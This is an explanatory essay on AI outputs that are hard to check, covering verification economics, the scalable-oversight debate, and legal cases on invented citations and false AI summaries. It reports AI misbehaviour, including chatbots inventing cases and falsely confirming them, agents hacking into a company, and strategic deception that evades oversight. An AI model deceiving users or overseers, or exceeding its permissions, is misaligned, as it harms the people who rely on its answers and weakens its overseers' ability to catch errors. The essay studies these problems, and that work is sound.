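# Hard-to-check AI outputs: effects on oversight, trust and responsibility for AI advice

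## What makes an AI answer hard to check

Checking, or verifying, an AI output means finding out whether it is correct or good, by any method, before or after someone acts on it. A chatbot can write a contract summary or a market forecast in seconds, but checking it may take a minute or weeks of an expert's time, or may not yet be possible. An output is hard to check when every check available to the person who must judge it is unreliable or takes a lot of time, money or expertise. That person is usually the user, who asks the AI and acts on its answer, but is sometimes the developer, the company that builds the system or offers it to the public.

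Suppose someone asks a chatbot to do three things. One is to complete a sudoku, a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three box must hold the digits 1 to 9. Filling the grid takes trial and error, but the person can find any mistake in the finished grid in a minute or two by reading through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues.

A tenant might ask an AI to summarize a tenancy agreement. The tenant could check the summary by reading the agreement, but that is the work the summary was meant to save. A layperson can also read every clause and still miss that the summary left out an important exception. A lawyer would probably notice the omission, but would charge for the review.

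The last request is for the chance that a house by a river will flood within ten years. The outcome will be known only long after the user has decided whether to buy the house. Even then, one flood would not show that an estimate of 20 per cent was wrong.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Some AI answers can be checked, but only with a lot of work. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators graded 200 answers that three leading AI models of the time had written to olympiad-level problems. They judged 1,860 separate steps using the official solutions, with three rounds of review. This took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per answer. Any later reader without access to the grades would have to repeat the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific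 papers, where the author structures an argument once but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

Delay and the need for an expert are harder to price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) combines them in a formula in which the cost of verifying a task equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler, the program that translates code for a machine, reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to succeed or fail. Delay adds to the cost because the checker remains answerable for the outcome in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost because a veteran can often foresee the outcome. But veterans charge more, and if their fees rise faster than their speed, expertise makes the check more expensive. The model is theoretical and the paper does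 not measure these costs, but the formula does explain why the flood forecast is hard to check even for someone who could read it in a minute.

Experts may also disagree. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't and on which competent people may differ. Fuzziness alone is not a serious problem, since people reliably recognise a picture of a bus even though they find it hard to define what makes it one. The paper is concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so that even agreement among experts is weak evidence that an answer is right. Its example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned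 the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

The way developers train AI systems can also make their answers hard to check. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If human reviewers give the scores, training tends to remove the mistakes they notice and leave the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

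A check that takes a lot of work is a different problem from having no reliable check at all. The difference is in the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check catches. If a laborious check has a high detection rate, people can reserve it for high-stakes answers or apply it to a random sample. They can also do the check once and reuse the result, as Pandit and colleagues did when they used their 200 graded answers to test 29 automated checkers. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step in those answers as correct. Since 58 per cent of the steps were correct, a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the experts on 58 per cent of the steps, even though its detection rate was zero.

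More money does little for a check that misses the errors. Ten reviewers with the same blind spot will miss the same mistake ten times. Nor can anyone measure the detection rate without a set of cases whose right answers are known, and for some questions no such set exists. A cheap and reliable check, on the other hand, helps the AI as well as the user. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, describes AI agents that did what looked like three to twelve months of useful software work when they could test their progress cheaply and keep correcting it. On research projects, where much depended on judgement, their poor choices were the main obstacle. (Jason Wei's "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* ties how trainable a task is to how checkable it is.)

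Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. A common idea is to split a hard question into parts that a person can judge and combine the judgements. According to the textbook chapter *Oversight*, such methods can work only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether it is.

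### Is checking easier than producing?

The optimistic case draws on computer science. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, and nobody knows a quick general way to solve it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for many problems confirming a solution is easier than finding one.

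In everyday life, judging something is often easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, points out that choosing the smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one. Psychologists have long distinguished recalling a name from picking it out of a list, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, which can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them. Leike acknowledges exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He is mainly concerned with whether the rule holds for the tasks we care about.

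John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the claim that checking is easier than producing fails in general. NP contains by definition only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the appeal to NP shows only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

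Claims about all cases, such as the claim that a program has no security holes, are also hard to check in practice. A programmer can write secure software using only constructions they understand, but they don't have that choice when checking a stranger's code. *Oversight* notes that the checker has to rule out every hole, because an attacker needs to find only one.

The argument also covers flaws that nobody thinks to look for. Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most goods in an ordinary house, such as the refrigerator and the desk chair, are worse than they need to be in ways that the buyer did not notice and would have paid to fix. Since these flaws do not affect what people buy, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Software from a contractor poses a similar problem. Tools can prove that code meets its specification, but specifying exactly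 what one wants can take as much work as writing the code.

Waiting for the result may not help either. In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. The launch fails, and a worker who made a backup part still cannot tell whether that part was sound.

One commenter on the essay objected that the original claim is a comparison, so a hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against it only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another pointed out that a buyer can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A third argued that a good code reviewer who cannot follow a piece of code sends it back and asks for something simpler, so the only dangerous outputs are those the reviewer feels sure about and has misjudged. The same approach answers the example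 of the program that stops, because a customer can insist on a program that obviously stops. Defenders of the optimistic view also say that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, even if it was hard to find. Proposals to let AI systems debate each other before a human judge depend on this.

Wentworth answers with the narrower claim that delegating safety work to AI would fail if even one property necessary for survival were hard to check, even if most of a system's properties were easy to check. The main candidate is the absence of strategic deception.

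The replies seem right about most ordinary delegation, where the person in charge can refuse what they do not understand and survive a few mistakes. They are much less convincing when a single missed error would be ruinous, or when the user would never find out that something had gone wrong. How common these situations are is an empirical question. Wentworth thinks the disagreement could be tested, but only at great expense, and the discussion produced no systematic evidence for either side.

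### When a check pays

Someone with one answer in hand does not have to settle that dispute. What matters is how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much a mistake would cost, and how good and how dear the available check is. Let p be the probability of an error, d the detection rate, L the loss if an error gets through and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

The left side is the loss the user can expect the check to prevent. In an invented example, an AI's answers are wrong 5 per cent of the time and acting on a wrong one costs $5,000, so using an answer unchecked carries an expected loss of $250. Some answers can be checked with a database lookup that costs $5 and catches 98 per cent of errors. Others can be checked only by an outside review, which costs $200 and catches 30 per cent.

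| Illustrative figures (p = 0.05, L = $5,000) | Database lookup | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, d | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Cost per answer, c | $5 | $200 |
| Expected loss prevented, p × d × L | $245 | $75 |
| Does the check pay? | Yes | No |
| Errors left after checking 1,000 answers | 1 | 35 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 0.1% | 3.6% |

The bottom rows show the results for 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, assuming that neither check rejects a correct answer. The lookup catches 49 errors and leaves one among 951 accepted answers. The review catches 15 and leaves 35 among 985. Users would have spent $200,000 on the review to reduce the error rate from 5 per cent to 3.6 per cent, and they might well trust the answers more than before because someone had reviewed them.

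Although the review would cost more than it saves, using the answer unchecked still carries an expected loss of $250. If the answer is worth less than that to the user, it is better not to use it. The review becomes worth paying for once a mistake would cost more than about $13,300.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a fuller version for employees who can hand a task to an AI. Its formula also multiplies the chance of an AI error by the chance of detecting it, and then by what the detection is worth to the worker. That worth is lower than the full loss because the worker has to redo the task and may get it wrong too. In this model, even a small difference in two workers' ability to detect errors can lead one to verify the AI's work and the other to pass it on unread.

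It also separates the person who decides whether to check from the organisation that bears most of the damage. In Huang and colleagues' example, the difference between success and failure is worth nearly twice as much to the employer as to the worker, so a check can be worthwhile for the firm even when a rational employee would skip it. Who bears L depends partly on the law, which courts and legislatures can change.

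The rule is only as good as the numbers that go into it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends testing reviewers on unseen cases that others have independently judged. Errors planted for the purpose show only how well reviewers detect errors of the planted kind. The test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. The paper takes its measure from signal detection theory:

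d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In the rule, d is the hit rate, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 98 per cent of errors but also rejects half of all sound answers scores about 2.1. A reviewer who catches 84 per cent of errors and rejects 2 per cent of sound answers scores about 3.0, and is better at telling the two apart despite the lower detection rate.

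Estimating p takes more work as systems improve. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that the work needed to verify calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, grows without limit as errors become rarer. Even on a standard exam of 14,042 questions, of which the model got about 16 per cent wrong, the test could not measure calibration more finely than about 2.8 percentage points. Asking another language model to grade the answers does not solve the problem, because without some answers known to be correct, no method can guarantee a useful estimate in the worst case.

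### What kind of good is AI advice?

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer learns only by using them. A dress is mostly a search good, and a tin of tuna is an experience good. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which are goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

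AI advice can be any of the three, depending on the question and on who asks it. The completed sudoku is a search good. A recipe is an experience good, because the user finds out whether it is any use by cooking it. The summary of the agreement is close to a credence good for the tenant. If the landlord never invokes the missing clause, the tenant never learns of the mistake, and if a dispute goes badly, many other things could be the cause. A housing lawyer could check the same summary before using it.

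Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how Reddit users deal with legal advice from chatbots in *Credible, Not Always Correct*. A minority checked the advice by putting the question to several models, and some asked other Reddit users to assess it before they acted. Others acted on it because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them. The researchers conclude that the advice's practical influence depends on its credibility and not its accuracy, as one would expect of a credence good. People who post about their legal problems may not be typical users, though. Comparing several models is also a weaker check than it seems, because models trained on similar data can make the same error.

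When buyers cannot check, they tend to rely on reputation. *LLM verification* (2025) predicts that AI will make reputation matter less where human judgement determines what is good, because checking becomes easy there, and more where the answer depends on facts about the world. Darby and Karni worried about sellers who know that a service is unnecessary and sell it anyway, as a surgeon might. But a chatbot's developer usually doesn't know whether a particular answer is right, because nobody there has looked at it. A seller's honesty therefore protects a chatbot's user much less than it protects a patient.

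Five of the ten cases that follow concern people who rely on AI answers and the law that decides who pays when an answer is wrong. They range from invented court citations, which a lawyer can look up in minutes, to injured people who cannot prove what went wrong inside a product. The other five concern people who build and supervise AI, and range from code that a computer can test to safety research whose conclusions nobody can yet confirm. Each case covers who could have checked, what checking would have required, whether anyone did it, and what happened next.

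## Invented citations in court filings: a cheap check that is often skipped

Lawyers in US courts support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, usually with the volume and page where each decision appears. Anyone can enter a citation on a free website and see within a minute or two whether the decision exists. The check is so quick and reliable that the loss it can prevent makes it worth doing for practically every citation an AI supplies, yet many people who file documents in court skip it.

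Roberto Mata's suit against the airline Avianca made the problem famous. Mata said a metal serving cart had struck and injured his knee on a flight to New York, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers opposed the request with a filing that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz wrote the filing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for flow and grammar. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they had looked up the cases and could not find most of them.

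The judge could not find several of them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that Schwartz had looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and told them to write to every judge the fake opinions named as an author. Much of the order concerns the weeks in which the lawyers stood by the cases, and Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

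The French lawyer Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions from around the world which found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually citations. The list grew from 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, or about five a day. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported a similar rate of five or six a day for December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, attributed 885 of the 1,492 American entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October.

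These figures don't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. The list includes decisions that only warned someone, and it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. AI-assisted filings are probably far more numerous than the cases listed. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers. Such errors also come to light unusually often in court, because the other side has a strong reason to look for them.

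Most of the penalties are modest. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, though the sums mix fines with opponents' legal fees. The largest, $110,204.38, came from orders of December 2025 and March 2026 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. A correction in that case deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. In June 2026 a federal appeals court, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

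### Why people skip the check

Invented decisions look like real ones. The *Varghese* opinion carried a docket number and the names of three real federal judges, and it discussed the question in dispute, whether a bankruptcy stops the clock on a claim against an airline. Castel read it closely and called its legal analysis gibberish. The opinion opens with a wrongful-death claim and turns into a dispute about an overbooked flight. Schwartz did not believe ChatGPT could make up a case. He testified that he thought it had found the decision somewhere, and that the decision was perhaps unpublished or hard to get. His failed search should have stopped him from relying on the case, but he took it to mean that he had looked in the wrong place.

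LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years. Deadlines make that kind of trust more tempting. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two after the local lawyer took responsibility for the errors.

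Some people do check, by asking the same chatbot whether its citation is real. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) gives an example in a lawsuit against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. A woman without a lawyer had cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision on arbitration clauses. No such decision exists, and the page she cited belongs to a case about unpaid overtime. The complaint includes a screenshot of a conversation about *Carr* in which ChatGPT said it knew the case and gave the same volume, page and year, along with a summary that matched her description. The citation and the confirmation both came from ChatGPT, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the case is real.

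Others lack access to the databases that lawyers use. Mata's lawyers blamed a limited research subscription, a poor excuse because Schwartz admitted knowing about free sites. People without lawyers have a better claim to that excuse. Two of the invented cases in *Mata* were cited only by a number from Westlaw, a paid database, so a person without a subscription could not have looked them up by that number. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools, and thinks it is a scandal that the tools have let so many of them down.

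When someone skips the check, much of the work falls to opponents and judges, who have to hunt for cases that don't exist. Opponents sometimes recover their expenses. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

### When the case is real but the description is wrong

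Looking up a citation shows only whether the case exists. In *Mata*, Charlotin counts ten invented cases and seven misrepresented ones. Avianca's lawyers had complained that they could find only a few of the cases, and that those did not support the points for which Mata's side had cited them.

Mata's lawyers cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 appeals court decision. No such decision exists, but the US Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996. That case concerned the damages that relatives can claim after a death, and did not discuss the effect of a bankruptcy. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a real case and might have stopped there.

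To catch a misdescribed case, the checker has to read the opinion, separate what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing, and find out whether later courts still follow it. A lawyer who works in the field can do this, but a layperson often can't, even with the full text.

Software should be better at catching invented cases than misdescribed ones, because a program can match citations against a database. Charlotin has built a reference checker called PelAIkan, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider whether such tools could save judges work. Lawyers who pay for a specialist research tool still need to check its output. Some of these tools retrieve real legal documents before composing an answer, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found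 hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with trusted suppliers.

The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. A checker would have had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the error, because no database of cases would have exposed it.

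### Whoever signs must check

American courts could already deal with these filings under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires every filing to be signed by a lawyer or, if a party has no lawyer, by that party. By presenting a filing, a person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that the rule makes lawyers gatekeepers for the accuracy of what they file. The law firm shares the responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional.

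The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing professional duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. Its ethics opinions guide lawyers and regulators but don't bind them. Vaquill reports that, under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task, and a firm's managers should set clear policies. This leaves lawyers room for judgement about how much to check an AI summary of a thousand documents, but very little when they can look up a citation in a minute. One state went further in 2026 and amended its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which also covers misdescribed cases.

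Judges have become less patient with invented citations. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who said ignorance of the risks is no longer an excuse, fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. The judge also granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits, so an invented citation is poor evidence that the argument is wrong.

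The signer's duty works well for lawyers, who are able to check citations, could lose their licence, and know that the other side will check too. It works much less well for people without lawyers. Rule 11 also binds them, but they often cannot tell whether a real case helps them, and a fine means little to someone who cannot pay it. The opposing party then has to pay for dealing with the filing, and one such party has sued the AI developer.

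### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. According to Nippon's complaint of March 2026, she uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and received the answer that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which ChatGPT had drafted. The judge denied it within weeks, writing that second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen a lawsuit. Nippon counts 21 further motions in that case and 44 motions and other requests in a second one, and puts its costs at about $300,000.

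If this account is right, Dela Torre used the chatbot to check a lawyer who knew the case and had already answered her question correctly. The lawyer's answer gave her a good way to check the chatbot's advice.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, aiding her abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence, which an Illinois statute forbids. It asks for $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in the state. Kalish points out that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the licensing law, which exempts people who act for themselves but not their helpers. A 1917 Illinois statute that bars corporations from providing legal services looks like a better fit for OpenAI, but Nippon did not invoke it.

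OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argues that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. It also argues that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so, and that the judge in her case had to decide whether her arguments were any good. OpenAI adds that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. A Munich court has considered a similar defence in a case about Google's AI Overviews. On the other two claims, OpenAI argues that a system that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent the law requires.

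Nippon replies that a tool's maker is responsible for it, and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, as shown by how it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. Nippon has since cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon says does not match the description of a mere text predictor. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

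Lawyers disagree about which claim is most likely to succeed. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that licensing is the wrong issue, because licensing laws regulate people who present themselves as lawyers. It would treat the dispute as one about a badly designed product, and it finds the other two claims more promising, since they do not require a court to hold that an AI can practise law. A Daily Journal commentary also doubts those two, because Nippon would have to connect OpenAI's knowledge and intent to Dela Torre's actions.

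Nippon's strongest argument concerns who could have prevented the harm. Dela Torre could not tell a sound motion from a hopeless one, and Nippon had no control over her chats. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT responds when someone describes a binding settlement and asks how to get out of it. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit tailored legal advice, which Nippon says it should have done earlier. But a change to the terms of use does little to protect someone who already trusts the chatbot more than her lawyer.

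OpenAI's strongest argument concerns the right to represent oneself. A bad motion costs the other side nothing until someone files it, and courts have ways to deal with bad motions. If developers had to pay for every weak argument users took to court, they would probably refuse to help with legal questions, and people with a good case and no lawyer would lose that help too. OpenAI's argument about knowledge also has merit. If telling ChatGPT about a contract counted as telling OpenAI, the company would legally know about every contract any user had ever mentioned.

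Invented citations are a small part of the case. Nippon's complaint identifies only one, *Carr*, and a search was enough to expose it. The motion to reopen relied on a real procedural rule, so looking up the citation would not have warned Dela Torre that she would lose.

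## Google's AI Overviews: can a company answer that users should check?

For many searches, Google shows an AI Overview above the ordinary results, a short answer that its AI writes from web pages. Icons in the text lead to pages that may support each part. A user who doubts a claim can open the page and look for it, often within a few minutes. When an Overview made false claims about two German publishers, Google argued in court that users know they need to check.

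### The two publishers

In January 2026, a search for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam" produced an Overview that began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed supposed signs of the scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and ended with advice for victims. It also named GeraMond, a subsidiary's imprint for books and magazines on technology and history. Six days later, a second search produced an Overview with the further claim that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never taken place. Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" when someone typed the shop's name.

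The Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) found that these claims mixed up the publishers with other companies. Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with that business or accused them of changing names. Anyone who opened the links could have seen this quickly. Some of the milder claims, such as poor customer service, may have come from online reviews, and a reader could not have learned from the links whether those reviews were true.

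The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

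On 28 May the court forbade Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is an interim injunction, which protects a claimant quickly without a full trial, so the publishers did not have to prove their case fully. A sworn statement was enough to show that they had no connection with the other companies. They asked the court to stop the claims and did not seek money.

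### Why the links did not protect Google

Google wanted the court to treat an Overview like a list of search results. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled that a search engine must act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Federal Court reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists and cannot reasonably examine all those pages in advance. It also thought that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, so the law should not make them unworkable.

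The Munich court held that an Overview is Google's own statement because Google's AI had reworded the material, arranged it under its own headings and answered the user's question with a yes. Above all, the AI had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google is responsible for what the AI produces, since only Google controls the AI and its algorithms, and that Overviews are not indispensable, since people can navigate the internet with ordinary links.

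Google objected that the links show users where the information comes from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to compare an Overview with its sources, but held that a company remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts apply the same principle to newspapers, where some people read only the front page. If a headline makes a complete claim, the publisher cannot rely on the article inside to correct it. An Overview can also be understood on its own, and the ones in this case gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

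Google can also check an Overview against the pages behind it without contacting their authors. The court said that only Google controls the AI. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) overstates this by reporting that, in the court's view, only Google can make the comparison.

Comparing every Overview with its sources before anyone sees it would be a much larger job than investigating complaints. The court did not decide whether Google must check before it receives a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not made the comparison. But the court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this refusal may affect search companies more than the finding that an Overview is Google's own statement.

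The court was also concerned that victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. They would also have had no effective claim against Google if it had to remove only obviously unlawful statements, because the error was not obvious from the Overview alone. Google itself told the court that it did not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies.

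The result for each statement depended partly on who had the burden of proof. Google had to prove that the damaging factual statements were true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough. The publishers lost on the statement that they worked with a particular debt collector, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden to Google and the publishers had offered no evidence against it.

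The opening sentence was harder to classify. The court treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which cannot be true or false, but banned the sentence because the opinion rested mainly on the false connection with the other companies. The court also gave the opinion less weight than a person's because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction.

### Other German cases and the appeals

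Google told Reuters on 12 June that it would appeal. The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way Overviews generally work (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false*). In Germany, an appeal against an interim injunction goes no further than the higher regional court, so this proceeding will not reach the Federal Court of Justice.

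In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website whether its two directors, who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in later answers gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the clinic for misleading customers and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026.

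The clinic's defence was similar to Google's, arguing that people know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the same website, which were accurate. The Hamm court replied that general experience does not support this. It said many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected patients to distrust. The judges gave no data on what consumers believe, but experiments on trust have tested similar assumptions.

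After the complaint, the clinic had a new instruction added to the chatbot, along with a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. The court found that the clinic could easily have done this before the launch. It did not decide who is responsible when a user provokes an error with a loaded question. A search that pairs a company's name with "scam" might count as a loaded question, although Google would have a weak case for blaming the user for a word that Google suggested.

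CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* listed the Hamm judgment in June 2026 as not yet final, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, expects that court to consider who is responsible for an AI's statements. Its ruling might not settle Google's case, though, because the Hamm court applied unfair competition law to a business that used a chatbot to talk to its own customers.

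Vetrugno also cites decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees the German courts converging on liability. A Berlin decision of 1 June makes that less certain. According to Grünecker, the Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The two courts therefore disagree about how ordinary users understand AI summaries. This matters because, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains, a company largely loses a search engine's special protection once users take an AI answer as the company's own statement. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the company's own could lead companies to suppress too much.

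### Do users open the sources, and would it help?

In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1 per cent of their visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary.

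Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The difference between 8 and 15 per cent doesn't prove that summaries stop people clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others. The 1 per cent figure also leaves out other ways of checking, and many searches may not be worth checking. Still, a rate of 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with a defence that relies on users opening the sources.

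Users who opened the sources would not always be able to confirm the answer either. The AI startup Oumi tested Overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of more than four thousand short factual questions with known answers. The Decoder reports that Overviews using Google's Gemini 3 model answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly, but that the linked pages did not support 56 per cent of those correct answers.

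Out of 100 answers, about 40 were correct and supported by the links, 51 were correct but unsupported, and 9 were wrong. A user who rejected every unsupported answer would lose 51 correct ones to avoid at most 9 errors. Because at least 85 per cent of the unsupported answers were correct, users might reasonably conclude that a missing source means little, and so ignore that warning sign in a case like the publishers'.

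Google objected that the questions do not reflect what people search for and that SimpleQA itself contains mistakes. Both points make the 91 per cent figure a less reliable guide to everyday searches. Short questions with one known answer may be easier or harder for an Overview than a question about a small company's reputation. Google also maintains that the overwhelming majority of Overviews are accurate. Oumi's result is compatible with that claim, but high average accuracy does not help a company that the AI has confused with another one.

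### Air Canada and OpenAI

Courts elsewhere have considered the same defence. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but Air Canada did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule, so Moffatt could easily have found the mistake by reading it.

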